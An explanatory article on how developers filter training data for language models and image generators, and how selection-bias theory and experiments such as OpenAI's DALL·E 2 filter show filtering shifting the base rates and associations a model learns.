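# What removing content from training data does to a model's picture of the world

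## How training data is filtered and what a model learns from the rest

Large language models and image generators learn from text and pictures that their developers gather mostly from the web. Before training, developers delete some of this material. Some of the deleted pages look abusive, pornographic or dangerous, but far more just look worthless. The material that remains is called the corpus, and any rule, word list or automatic classifier that selects what to delete is called a filter. A model trained on the corpus learns from a filtered sample, but the corpus doesn't include the filter itself. Finding out how far the model's statistics, knowledge and judgement differ from those of a model trained on everything requires both statistical theory and experiments.

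### Pretraining

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position in a document, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The lower the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next, the larger the penalty. The training procedure adjusts the model's internal weights to reduce this penalty, and repeats the process across trillions of tokens.

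Suppose a corpus contains 100 sentences that begin "The capital of Australia is", of which 97 continue with Canberra and three with Sydney. The forecast with the lowest average penalty is 97% for Canberra and 3% for Sydney, so pretraining pushes the model's probabilities towards the relative frequencies in the corpus. If a filter deleted 90 of the Canberra sentences, the best forecast for Sydney would rise to 30%, even though Canberra would still be the capital.

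A model would learn little from counting alone, because most sentences occur only once, so it has to pool evidence from similar contexts. Deleting text in one place can therefore change the model's predictions elsewhere, and deleting every page on a subject may still leave some knowledge of it behind. Image generators similarly fit the distribution of their training pictures and captions.

Text frequency (how often people write about a thing) already differs from world frequency (how often the thing happens) before developers process the data. Developers then change text frequency on purpose. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives unusually full figures for Beam, an open-weight model (one whose trained weights anyone can download). Beam was pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens drawn from 13.7 trillion distinct ones. Its developers used the code in the corpus 2.3 times on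 average, the English web pages 1.5 times, and the non-English web text less than once. Code made up 35% of the tokens Beam trained on, far more than its share of human writing.

### Kinds of filter

*What Are They Filtering Out* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveys 55 technical reports on English language models and sorts the filtering methods they describe into eight groups.

The simplest filter is a word blocklist. The standard example comes from C4, a corpus that Google researchers built from a 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They took an online list titled "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words" and deleted every page that contained even one word from it, whatever the page was about.

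A toxicity classifier scores a whole text. Perspective, a classifier from Google's sister company Jigsaw, was trained on online forum comments that human annotators had marked for profanity, insults, threats or attacks on identity. It rates a text from 0 (unlikely to be toxic) to 1 (very likely). In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) consider it much more accurate than word lists, but note that it flags some neutral text and that its training data reflects the annotators' norms.

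To filter for quality, the developer picks a reference source, trains a classifier to tell it from ordinary web pages, and keeps the pages that resemble it. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, the reference was Wikipedia, books and a set of web pages that Reddit users had linked to; for Meta's LLaMA it was pages cited as references in Wikipedia. Unusual writing can pass a blocklist or toxicity filter but fail a quality classifier because it doesn't resemble the reference source. Longpre and colleagues found that medical papers, academic writing and computer code all score low on predicted quality, and warn that filtering with a narrow reference source may remove useful specialist text.

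Developers can also remove whole sites or whole subjects. RefinedWeb, the corpus behind the Falcon models, excludes web addresses on a blocklist that its developers compiled. The clearest public example of removing a subject is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), in which EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and its partners tried to remove knowledge useful for biological weapons. They listed about 6,000 terms that seldom appear outside discussions of that subject and searched more than 400 million documents for them. The strict version of their filter deleted any document that contained at least two of the terms, while the milder version sent those documents to a classifier for further review.

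All of these act on whole documents or sites. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) instead filters individual tokens and leaves the rest of the document in place.

### Thresholds and errors

A classifier gives each document a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold at which deletion starts. Longpre and colleagues applied two filters to C4 at several thresholds, using Perspective to score toxicity and the classifier Google used for PaLM and GLaM to score quality. On both scales a higher score is worse, and the filter deletes everything above the threshold.

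| Threshold | Share of C4 kept, toxicity filter | Share of C4 kept, quality filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.975 | – | 91% |
| 0.95 | 98% | 84% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 73% |
| 0.7 | 86% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 76% | – |
| 0.3 | 61% | – |

Perspective's documentation recommends thresholds from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the user's goals. Two developers could follow this advice on C4 and both report that they had filtered for toxicity, though one had deleted 5% of the corpus and the other 39%.

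Every threshold produces two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless document that the filter deletes, and a false negative is a harmful one that it keeps. Lowering the threshold produces more false positives and fewer false negatives. Even a low false positive rate can add up to many deleted documents, because harmless documents usually outnumber harmful ones by a wide margin. For example, one of Beam's page filters looks for scanned pages on which the text-recognition software got stuck repeating text. It wrongly flags only 0.06% of clean pages, yet about one in ten of the pages it flags is clean.

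A filter's errors are hard to identify because often nobody knows the right answer. Longpre and colleagues say that "toxic" in their paper means only that a document set off the classifier. Quality is even harder to define. Reflection AI tested two widely used open quality classifiers, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, on a small set of pages chosen to be tricky, including some well-written pages on taboo subjects. It measured how often each classifier ranked a good page above a bad one. Random guessing would score 0.5, DCLM scored 0.65, and FineWeb-Edu scored 0.52. Reflection AI picked the pages and decided which were good, so the scores partly reflect its own taste, which itself illustrates how hard it is to define quality objectively.

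Developers who fear harm put up with many false positives because keeping a harmful document can do more damage than removing a harmless one. A missed document about making a pathogen more dangerous might teach the model something that no later safeguard fully removes, while a lost page of ordinary biology probably has many near-equivalents that survive. EleutherAI's blocklist deleted roughly 10% of the training data, much of it benign, and the group still thought that filtering too little was the more common worry. This seems right on average, but it is less reassuring if the harmless losses fall heavily on one kind of writing or one group of people, since the general-knowledge tests EleutherAI relied on would hardly detect that.

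Quality filters have a different purpose and remove much more text. Developers use them because there is more web text than they have the computing time to train on. After removing duplicates, Reflection AI had 52.7 trillion tokens of English web text. Simple rules about form cut this to 19.5 trillion, and classifiers then cut it to 9.7 trillion, less than a fifth of the starting amount. The company had already separated out its technical pages to filter them more gently. It found that a standard set of web filters would have removed between 80% and 88% of the technical text it finally kept.

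### What developers disclose

Reflection AI describes its quality filters in near-complete detail but says almost nothing about its safety filter. It reports in a single paragraph that automated filtering removed "not safe for work" content and personal data from Beam's corpus, and that future filtering will target individual harms, but it gives no definition, threshold or amount.

Model documentation from 2025 and 2026 tends to say little about how training data was filtered. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification" without further detail. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from the same week, has one sentence on a data processing pipeline, and the only purpose it gives is reducing personal information. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* is a little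 more specific about content, listing pornographic and violent material and child sexual abuse material, but it also gives no rule or quantity.

The companies have said slightly more about filtering out weapons information. OpenAI reused filters from GPT-4o to screen out hazardous text, especially on biosecurity, for its open-weight model, according to the model card quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Anthropic described an experiment on its Alignment Science Blog in 2025 in which a classifier found and removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. EleutherAI complained that year that no model provider had described its filtering method, how much data it removed, or how the filtering affected the model's capabilities.

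The EU's AI Act obliges providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and regulators have been able to enforce this duty since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form and describes it as a minimal baseline. Providers need only give a "general description of measures taken" to remove illegal content. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking". OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says that its measures "may include" keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares files with a database of known illegal ones.

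The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin grades these summaries. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 80 summaries that the lab has found and 46 models that, in its view, need one but lack it. It gives GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Claude Fable 5.1 a C and a D+. The grades cover the whole summary, and filtering is a small part of that. Full disclosure is evidently possible, since the small French developer Pleias earns an A+ for both transparency and usefulness on one of its summaries.

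Stella Biderman, who heads EleutherAI, told Fortune that companies keep quiet about their training data because they fear helping competitors and inviting copyright claims. In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of an index that scores AI companies on openness, Google argues that detailed reporting of training data would help attackers poison it. Google received a point for explaining the purpose of its data processing but none for its account of the methods or how it carries them out. Without such details, outsiders cannot work out the retention rate, the share of a given kind of text that survives filtering, for any of the most widely used models. Evidence about what filters do has to come mainly from researchers who build their own corpora and train smaller models on them.

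### How to measure a model's picture of the world

A model's "picture of the world" is a metaphor, and researchers can test it only by breaking it into parts they can measure. One part is the frequencies the model has learned. Researchers can get these from the probabilities it gives to different continuations of a sentence, and compare them with counts from the corpus or statistics about the world. Another part is the facts the model knows, which researchers measure with exams. EleutherAI, for example, used WMDP-Bio, which has about 1,200 multiple-choice questions on knowledge someone would need to make biological weapons.

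A model's picture of the world also includes the distinctions it can draw, such as that between an insult and a quotation of one. Researchers test these by giving the model labelled texts to sort, or by fitting a probe, a simple classifier, to its internal activations to see whether the difference registers there. The last part of the picture is the model's confidence, which is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the claims it gives a 70% chance turn out to be true.

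A model can do well on one of these parts and badly on another. It might have no idea how to make a nerve agent and still recognise a page of instructions for one. It might also badly misjudge how common some crime is while stating its estimate with great confidence. So a finding about which facts a model knows does not show how well calibrated it is.

The natural way to test a filter's effect on any of the four is to compare two models trained alike, except that only one had filtered data. Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters, changing the corpus along one dimension at a time, and then gave all of them the same further training for each test. EleutherAI trained models of 6.9 billion parameters with identical settings, so that it could attribute any difference in performance to the filter. Comparing two commercial models cannot isolate a filter's effect, because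 they differ in many other ways, including post-training, the later stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant and teaches it what to refuse.

An audit examines only the data, counting what the filter deleted and whom or what the deleted text was about. Audits are inexpensive, work on corpora of any size, and can describe the corpus exactly. They cannot show how much the deletions affect the model, which may learn the missing material from other pages or may lose abilities that nobody thought to measure. Longpre and colleagues both audited the data and trained models on it, and concluded that the data's measured characteristics did not easily predict a filter's effects. For example, biomedical text scored among the lowest for quality, but biomedical questions were among those on which quality filtering helped most.

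Matched pairs also have weaknesses. Filtering shrinks the corpus, and Longpre and colleagues note that some of the losses they saw after toxicity filtering may come from having less data rather than from removing toxic text. Training a third model after deleting the same amount of text at random would separate the two effects. Results also vary by chance. In its own comparisons, Reflection AI disregards any change in training efficiency below 5% because two runs of the same recipe can differ by that much. The best filter can also depend on model size. When Reflection AI tested how much English web text to keep, the best choice was the top three of twenty quality tiers for its smallest models and the top six for the largest it tried, so a result from a model of 1.5 billion parameters may not hold for one of 500 billion.

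## The filter as a selection rule

The statistical theory of sample selection predicts some of a filter's effects before anyone trains a model. Statisticians studied sample selection in surveys, hospitals and labour markets long before developers filtered web pages.

Let x be a document, and let p(x) be its share of everything the developer collected. Write S=1 if the filter keeps the document and S=0 if it deletes it. P(S=1 | x) is then the retention rate for documents like x, and P(S=1) is the retention rate overall. Kept copies of x make up p(x) · P(S=1 | x) of the original collection. Dividing by the share that survives overall gives their share of the filtered corpus:

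p(x | S=1) = p(x) · P(S=1 | x) / P(S=1)

A kind of text makes up a larger share of the data after filtering if its retention rate is above average, and a smaller share if its rate is below average. Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008) derive this relation from Bayes' rule in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*. A filter that deleted 30% of everything at random would leave all the shares unchanged.

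Suppose a developer has 1,000 texts about investment offers, of which 300 describe fraud. The filter keeps 20% of the fraud texts and 95% of the others, leaving 60 fraud texts and 665 others, or 725 in total. The fraud share falls from 30% to 60/725, or about 8.3%, which matches the formula's result of 0.30 × 0.20 / 0.725. A model that matched the filtered corpus would assign fraud a probability of about 8.3%, little more than a quarter of its frequency in the collected text. The original 30% may itself differ from the true rate of fraud among investment offers.

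### Deleting by context and deleting by outcome

Language models learn conditional probabilities: how likely an outcome y is in a context x. The same step, carried out within one context, gives

p(y | x, S=1) = p(y | x) · P(S=1 | x, y) / P(S=1 | x)

If deletion depends only on the context, the two retention rates on the right are equal and cancel. The conditional probability is then unchanged wherever the filter keeps any examples, though the model has fewer to learn from. Researchers call this covariate shift, which *Not Your Grandfathers Test Set* (2020) defines as selection that depends on an item's features and not on its label.

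If deletion depends on the outcome, the rates don't cancel. The effect is easiest to see in odds, the probability of a thing divided by the probability of its absence. Dividing the formula for "fraud" by the formula for "no fraud" removes the shared denominator:

odds after filtering = odds before filtering × (retention rate of fraud texts / retention rate of other texts)

In the example, multiplying the odds of 300:700 by 0.20/0.95 gives 60:665. In *Local case-control sampling*, Fithian and Hastie (2013) derive the same rule as a constant added to the log odds. They point out that the rule still holds if the retention rates vary between contexts, in which case the constant varies too.

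To compare the two kinds of deletion, suppose 400 of the 1,000 texts mention a promise of guaranteed returns. Of those 400, 240 describe fraud, as do 60 of the other 600. One filter selects by context, keeping 20% of the texts that mention the promise and 95% of the rest, whether or not they describe fraud. The other is the fraud filter from before, which uses the same retention rates whether or not a text mentions the promise.

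| Fraud share among | Unfiltered | Filtered by context | Filtered by outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts that mention the promise | 60% (240 of 400) | 60% (48 of 80) | 24% (48 of 200) |
| Texts that don't | 10% (60 of 600) | 10% (57 of 570) | 2.3% (12 of 525) |
| All texts | 30% (300 of 1,000) | 16% (105 of 650) | 8.3% (60 of 725) |

Filtering by context doesn't change either conditional probability, but it nearly halves the overall share of fraud because it removes the context in which fraud is common. A model trained on that corpus would answer well if the question mentioned the promise or ruled it out, but would underestimate the share of fraud if the question didn't say either way.

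Filtering by outcome lowers every figure in the column but preserves the odds ratio. A promise of guaranteed returns multiplies the odds of fraud by 13.5 both before and after filtering. The model could therefore still learn that the promise is a warning sign, and how strong a sign, while underestimating the risk of fraud whether or not the promise is present.

Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014), in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, prove that without outside data or extra assumptions, p(y | x) is recoverable from the selected sample if and only if selection is independent of the outcome given the context. Their proof constructs two different populations that produce identical samples. With the retention rates above, filtering a collection in which half the texts describe fraud would yield a corpus with 20/115 fraud, about 17%. An unfiltered collection with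 that same share of fraud would yield the same corpus, so no one could tell the two collections apart by gathering more data of the same kind.

The rule about context holds only if the context includes whatever the filter went by, and often it doesn't. A developer might delete forums by web address, regardless of what the posts say. But pretraining text may come without its address, and a sentence that opens "My landlord" tends to continue differently on a forum than in a newspaper. Deleting forums changes the mix of sources behind that opening, and so changes the prediction. The effect should fade once there is enough text to make the source obvious.

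### Why data goes missing

In *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), Rubin worked out when an analyst can ignore the process that caused data to be missing. The resulting classification has three categories, which Stef van Buuren's *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* illustrates with a weighing scale.

Data is missing completely at random if every item has the same chance of being lost, as when a weighing scale's batteries run out. A developer who keeps a random tenth of a web crawl to save computing time loses data this way.

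Data is called "missing at random", a confusing name, if the chance of being missing is equal only within groups that the analyst can observe. For example, a weighing scale might fail more often on soft surfaces, but someone recorded the surface each time. A developer would filter training data this way by deleting 80% of forum pages and 5% of news pages, choosing blindly within each group, and recording which group each page belonged to.

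Data is missing not at random if the chance that a value is missing depends on something unrecorded, which may be the value itself. For example, a scale might fail when it weighs heavy objects, leaving their weights unrecorded. A toxicity filter that deletes an account of an assault because of its content also makes data missing not at random, at least for a model trained on the filtered data.

Rubin showed that likelihood-based inference can ignore the missing-data process if the data is missing at random and the process has parameters distinct from those under study. This result assumes that the analyst still has the observed part of each incomplete record. Pretraining also fits a model by likelihood, but a document filter removes the whole record. The developer may hold the raw crawl and a log of deletions, while the model gets only the documents that remain. The same deletion can therefore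 be missing at random for the developer but not for the model. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) complain in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* that researchers have used the term inconsistently. When applied to filtered corpora, the term means little unless the writer specifies who observes what.

Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, modelled selection with two equations. One describes the outcome, Y = Xβ + U, where X holds the measured causes and U everything unmeasured. The other describes a selection score, Z = Wγ + V, and the analyst sees Y only if Z is at least zero. Among the visible cases, the average outcome is

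E(Y | X, W, Z ≥ 0) = Xβ + E(U | V ≥ −Wγ)

If the unmeasured parts U and V are independent, the last term is zero and selection does not bias the regression. If they are correlated, the term varies with W, and a regression that omits it will mix its effect into the coefficients on W. Wages are the classic example, because economists observe them only for people who have jobs. Having children may affect whether a woman takes a job without affecting what employers would pay her, but children can still appear to affect pay in data on working women.

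A filter can create a link between two features that was absent from the original collection. Suppose a filter removes accounts of injuries that score too high for goriness, and that slang and graphic detail both raise the score. Graphic detail tends to go with severe injuries, and slang doesn't. A slangy account then survives only if it has little graphic detail, so the surviving slangy accounts are mostly about minor injuries, while the surviving clinical ones include severe cases. A model trained on the remaining accounts would learn that slang goes with minor injuries. Something like this may happen in practice. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) warns that toxicity filters may disproportionately remove text in dialect.

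Heckman's correction estimates each case's chance of selection, uses it to compute the missing term, and adds that term to the regression. This requires some knowledge of the cases left out. It also assumes, as Bareinboim and colleagues note, that relationships are linear and errors are normally distributed. Next-token prediction meets neither assumption, so for language models the theory is more useful for explaining the bias than for removing it.

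Selection can also create a correlation between two unrelated things. Berkson described this for hospital patients in *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data* (1946). Catalog of Bias, an online reference on research errors, gives the example of gallbladder disease and diabetes. If either condition makes a hospital stay more likely, the two can be correlated among inpatients even if they are uncorrelated in the population.

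Suppose that half of 1,000 web pages are technical and half are well written, with no connection between the two, so there are 250 pages of each combination. A quality filter deletes the 250 that are neither. Half of the remaining technical pages are well written, compared with all of the remaining non-technical ones. A model trained on these pages would learn that technical pages are more likely to be badly written.

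In *Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models*, McMilin (2022) looked for this kind of effect in BERT and RoBERTa, two older models trained to fill in blanked-out words. A person's year of birth is almost unrelated to their gender, but both have influenced who gets a Wikipedia page. McMilin had the models fill in the pronoun in sentences about someone being, for example, a teenager in a given year between 1801 and 2001, averaging over 60 sentences per year. The probabilities of male and female pronouns shifted with the year, and larger versions of the models showed no clear improvement. This fits the theory, but McMilin had no model trained on unselected text for comparison, so the result doesn't establish that selection caused the shift. The selection also came from history and Wikipedia's editors rather than a developer's filter.

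### Material the filter never keeps

If the filter's retention rates are known, weighting the surviving texts can in principle correct for them. Counting each of the 60 surviving fraud texts 5 times and each of the 665 other surviving texts about 1.05 times restores the original totals of 300 and 700. Cortes and colleagues show that such weights remove the bias completely if they are exact. OpenAI used estimated weights of this kind for its image generator DALL·E 2.

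Weighting works less well as the filter gets stricter. At a retention rate of 1%, three fraud texts would have to represent 300, and any oddity in one of them would count 100 times. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) notes that weighting lowers bias but raises variance, and *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) reports that the errors can become excessively large under strong selection.

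If the filter keeps no fraud texts, none remain to be weighted. The corpus consists of the same 665 texts whether the original collection had no fraud texts, 300 or 3,000. Cortes and colleagues therefore assume that every kind of item has some chance of being kept.

Dunn and Beltran (2026), in *Beyond survivorship bias*, describe the same problem in drug development. Chemists set aside compounds with worrying structures and never tested them, so models that predict drug safety learned only from the compounds that got through. Generative AI now proposes molecules like the abandoned ones. Where a safety rule prevented every test of a kind of compound, reweighting can't recover the missing results. They add that a safety model's measured performance may stay the same even as the evidence stops supporting its use. They also warn against treating exclusion as proof that a compound was toxic. The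 point about performance applies directly to language models, because a test drawn from the filtered corpus can't reveal what the filter removed.

Zero retention is also more common than an average retention rate suggests. Most filters are deterministic, so they always keep or always delete a given document, and P(S=1 | x) for that document is either 1 or 0. A rate of 20% is an average over a group, and the 60 fraud texts that survive differ from the 240 deleted ones in whatever feature triggered the filter. Perhaps the survivors are court reports and the deleted texts are the swindlers' own letters. Counting each court report five times would restore the share of fraud in the corpus, but the letters would still be missing. With EleutherAI's strict blocklist, for example, any remaining text on the blocked subject came from documents that used at most one of the listed terms.

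### How deleting documents changes each prediction

So far x has stood for a whole document, but a language model predicts each token from its prefix, the tokens before it. The filter, on the other hand, judges the finished document. Of all the documents that share a prefix, a fraction p(next | prefix) · P(S=1 | prefix, next) continue with a given next token and survive the filter. Dividing by the fraction that survive at all gives what the model learns:

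p(next | prefix, S=1) = p(next | prefix) · P(S=1 | prefix, next) / P(S=1 | prefix)

P(S=1 | prefix, next) is the probability that the filter will keep a document that begins this way. Computing it means adding up the probabilities of every completion the filter would keep. *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) gives the same kind of sum for the related task of making a model's output obey a constraint.

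Suppose 100 documents share the same opening, followed by "He sent the adviser his savings and". The next word is "never" in 40 of them, as in "never heard from him again", and "soon" in the other 60, as in "soon retired". Many of the unhappy stories later quote threats or abuse, so the filter keeps only a quarter of them, compared with 90% of the happy ones. That leaves 10 documents with "never" and 54 with "soon", so the probability of "never" drops from 40% to 10/64, about 16%.

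Neither the prefix nor the word "never" would set off a filter. The filter deleted those documents for something that came later, perhaps by hundreds of words. A model trained on the remaining documents has learned even the most harmless openings only from documents that ended acceptably, so it will expect such endings more often than they occur in the original collection.

The fraction in the formula measures how much the next token changes the document's chance of survival. If the choice of token makes no difference to that chance, the fraction is 1 and the prediction is unchanged. The distortion is therefore greatest where one continuation is much more likely than another to get the document removed. When we multiply the fractions along a whole document, each numerator cancels the next denominator, which leaves P(S=1 | x) / P(S=1), the factor in the selection formula for whole documents.

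One filter can therefore select by both outcome and context within the same document, because each token is an outcome for the words before it and part of the context for the words after it. If a single passage halfway through a document determines whether the filter keeps it, the filter distorts the predictions leading up to the passage but not the later ones, provided some documents with that passage survive. If none do, P(S=1 | prefix) is zero for every prefix that contains the passage, the formula is undefined, and the model has to extrapolate.

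Pachet and Roy (2026) show in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* that these probabilities are hard to get from a model that is already trained. Requiring a text to start in a certain way is easy, but requiring the finished text to have some property means knowing, at every step, the chance that the text will end up with that property. They prove that computing such chances exactly is intractable in general. Filtering before pretraining avoids the calculation, because the developer removes the unacceptable documents and the model estimates the new probabilities from the rest.

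Some indirect evidence suggests that the mix of documents matters most near the beginning of a text. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) added twice as much text with its words shuffled to a corpus of 670 million tokens. This made a model of 330 million parameters better on average at predicting ordinary web text, but not at predicting the first token of a document, where the model cannot tell whether shuffled text will follow. They added documents instead of deleting them, but in both cases the prefix gradually reveals what kind of document it belongs to.

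### Deleting single tokens

If the developer deletes only the offending tokens, the earlier part of each document stays in the training data. The model would still learn from all 100 stories about the adviser that "never" follows 40% of the time. The distortion now occurs at the position of the deleted token, where the model gives that token's share of the probability to other words.

Deleting only an unwanted word can also distort what a model learns. Suppose that in a set of short film reviews 45% read "not bad", 5% "not good" and 50% "really good", and the developer wants to remove the word "bad". Deleting whole reviews leaves "not good" with 5 out of 55, about 9%. If the developer deletes only the word, the model still learns to write "not" half the time. But it has only been trained to predict "good" after "not", so half of its reviews will read "not good", which turns mild praise into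 criticism.

Researchers who control the output of trained models encounter the same difference. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) points out that removing "bad" from the model's options at every step keeps the word out, but gives a different distribution from that of texts that happen not to contain it. *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling* (2024) describes the step-by-step method as favouring sequences that are locally likely over those that are likely as a whole.

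*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* tested both kinds of deletion in training, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. In one version of token deletion, the model could read the flagged tokens but wasn't trained to predict them. In another, a placeholder replaced them, so the model also couldn't use them as context for later words. At 521 million parameters, deleting tokens harmed the prediction of biology texts less than deleting documents did, for the same harm to the prediction of medical texts. At 1.8 billion parameters, the placeholder version reduced the model's performance on medical text as much as cutting its training computation by a factor of more than 7,000 would have. For document filtering, the factor was about 30.

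These figures measure lost ability, so they don't test the prefix formula, which is about learned frequencies. The two methods were also less distinct than in the film example, because the classifier that flagged tokens read the text on both sides of them. Whether a token was filtered out could still depend on what came after it.

### Where real networks may depart from the theory

The formulas describe the filtered corpus, and they describe the model only if it reproduces the corpus's probabilities. To do so, it needs enough examples of each context, enough capacity to represent them all, and training that neither stops too early nor runs so long that the model memorises individual documents. What the model learns about one subject must also not change its predictions about others. No real network meets these conditions fully.

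Fithian and Hastie give a made-up example of what limited capacity can do. Oatmeal raises the risk of a rare disease in the 10% of people with a family history of it and lowers the risk in everyone else, but the statistical model can only give oatmeal a single effect. When the model is fitted to the whole population, oatmeal appears to multiply the odds of disease by about 4, because most of the cases that matter are in the high-risk group. When it is fitted to a sample with equal numbers of sick and healthy people, the multiplier is about 0.44, so oatmeal appears protective. By the odds rule, this sampling should have shifted every group's log-odds by the same amount and left the effect of oatmeal unchanged. The rule did hold for the data, but the estimate changed because the model was too simple to represent a different effect in each group.

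Large networks are far more flexible than that, and Mohri and colleagues have evidence that size helps. They trained models on an unfiltered web sample and on five filtered versions of it, then measured how well the models predicted three other collections of text. At 15 million parameters, four of the filtered versions seemed likely to stay ahead of the unfiltered sample however long the model trained. From 330 million parameters upwards, the unfiltered sample overtook all five, given enough training. They suggest that a large model can handle different kinds of text in separate components, while in a small one they compete for the same space, and they prove a version of this for a simple linear model. If they are right, changing the mix of contexts does little harm to a large model's conditional probabilities. They don't expect size to protect a model when the conditional probabilities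 in the data are themselves wrong. For example, a model that reads often enough that the capital of France is Copenhagen will learn it. A filter that deletes by outcome also changes the conditional probabilities, so size alone shouldn't protect a model from it.

Networks also generalise from one subject to another, which the formulas leave out. Mohri and colleagues sketch a model of this in which a prediction is a weighted vote of the training examples, with similar examples counting for more. The odds rule still holds, but its retention rates become averages over everything the network treats as similar. Suppose there are also 1,000 texts about charity appeals, 300 of them describing fraud, and the filter removes none of them. Suppose too that examples from the other subject count half as much as examples from the same one. The predicted fraud share for charity appeals then falls from 30%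 to about 24%. For investment offers it falls to 17% instead of 8.3%, because the charity texts raise it. Even if the filter had deleted every text about investment fraud, the prediction for investment offers would still be about 13%. A model can therefore make predictions about material it has never seen, based on the most similar texts that survived the filter, and those texts may be a poor guide.

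If developers use some documents more than once, as Reflection AI did with Beam's code, the retention rate in the formula should be the average number of uses. Removing duplicates lowers that number for text that many sites copy.

Filtering also makes a corpus smaller, so a training run of a given length repeats it more often. The strictest filter that Mohri and colleagues tried kept 2.1% of their 670 million tokens, or about 14 million. A run of 1.4 billion tokens would go through the full sample about twice and the filtered one about a hundred times. In their experiments on unfiltered and more loosely filtered text, models could begin to get worse at predicting new text after around that many passes. By then a model may be reciting particular pages, which is weak evidence of how common their contents are.

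## Base rates

A base rate is how common something is in a given population. The clearest published example of a filter changing the base rates a model learns comes from OpenAI, which measured the change in 2022 while preparing training data for its image generator DALL·E 2.

### The DALL·E 2 filter

OpenAI wanted to keep graphic violence and sexual images out of a dataset of hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. It trained classifiers on a few hundred positive and negative examples per category, then improved them by having people label the pictures that the classifiers were likely to get wrong. It set the thresholds to catch nearly all the violent and sexual images, even if that meant removing many harmless pictures. The filters deleted about 5% of the dataset, and most of what they deleted didn't break OpenAI's content policy.

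To test the filters, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with the same settings, one on the unfiltered data and one on the filtered data. The filtered model produced less explicit material, as intended. But given the prompt "a ceo", it also produced almost only men, while the unfiltered model produced a smaller majority of men.

OpenAI suggested two reasons why a filter for sexual content would retain a smaller share of the pictures of women than of men. The collected pictures may show women in sexualised contexts more often, in which case even an accurate filter would have this effect. The classifiers may also have been biased, flagging harmless pictures of women by mistake.

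The filters judged only the pictures, but every picture had a caption, so OpenAI could count words in the captions before and after filtering. The frequency of "woman" fell by 14% and that of "man" by 6%. (Later in the same post OpenAI lists the two words in the opposite order, which looks like a slip, since the first statement is explicit and matches what the models did.)

OpenAI illustrates its remedy with a dataset that is half cat photos and half dog photos. If a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, two-thirds of the remaining photos are cats. Counting each remaining dog photo twice during training restores the balance to half and half.

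OpenAI needed to find the weights automatically because real pictures don't come sorted into two kinds. It drew equal numbers of pictures from the unfiltered and filtered datasets and trained another classifier to predict which dataset each picture came from. If the classifier gives a picture an 80% chance of being from the unfiltered dataset, pictures like it are four times as common there as in the filtered one, and the picture gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. In the cat and dog example, the classifier would give dog photos a 60% chance and cat photos about 43%. Their weights would be 1.5 and 0.75, so a dog photo would again count twice as much as a cat photo.

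This works only if the classifier is fairly crude. A perfect one would learn the filter itself and give every surviving picture the same weight, which corrects nothing. OpenAI therefore used a simple classifier on top of a small version of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. This classifier could detect broad categories that had lost pictures without reliably predicting which individual pictures the filter would delete.

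OpenAI then trained the filtered model further with these weights. On the examples where OpenAI had noticed a bias, the model's output came much closer to that of the unfiltered model. With the weights applied to the captions, the changes in "man" and "woman" shrank to about 1%. One rose and the other fell, but it isn't certain which because of the inconsistent order.

Reweighting the remaining images couldn't restore the deleted ones, and OpenAI aimed only to match the unfiltered data. The unfiltered model already produced more images of men than women for the prompt "a ceo", and the reweighting did not correct this imbalance.

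According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), OpenAI loosened the broad filters for sexual and violent images that it had used for DALL·E 2 and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. OpenAI says this enlarged the dataset and reduced the bias against generating women, but gives no figures for either. By default, DALL·E 3 tended to produce people who looked white, young and female. This can't be attributed to the new filters, because OpenAI changed much else between the two models and published no comparison of models that differed only in their filtering.

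### Why the "ceo" pictures changed so much

The change in caption counts seems too small to explain the change in images of chief executives. If a dataset has equal numbers of women and men and loses 14% of the women and 6% of the men, women make up 86 of every 180 people left, or 47.8%. The filter multiplies the odds of a woman by 0.86/0.94, or about 0.915. A model that drew women 30% of the time before filtering would draw them about 28% of the time afterward, a difference nobody would notice in a page of sample images.

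OpenAI doesn't give percentages for "a ceo", but suppose the share of women fell from 30% to 3%. For the filter alone to cause this, pictures of female chief executives would have had to survive at about 7% of the rate for male ones. That is hard to believe of a filter that was meant to remove sex and violence and deleted 5% of the data. It is quite possible that the filter removed women disproportionately more from pictures of chief executives than from the whole dataset, since a word count over all captions would miss this, but the loss would have to be enormous to explain such a drop.

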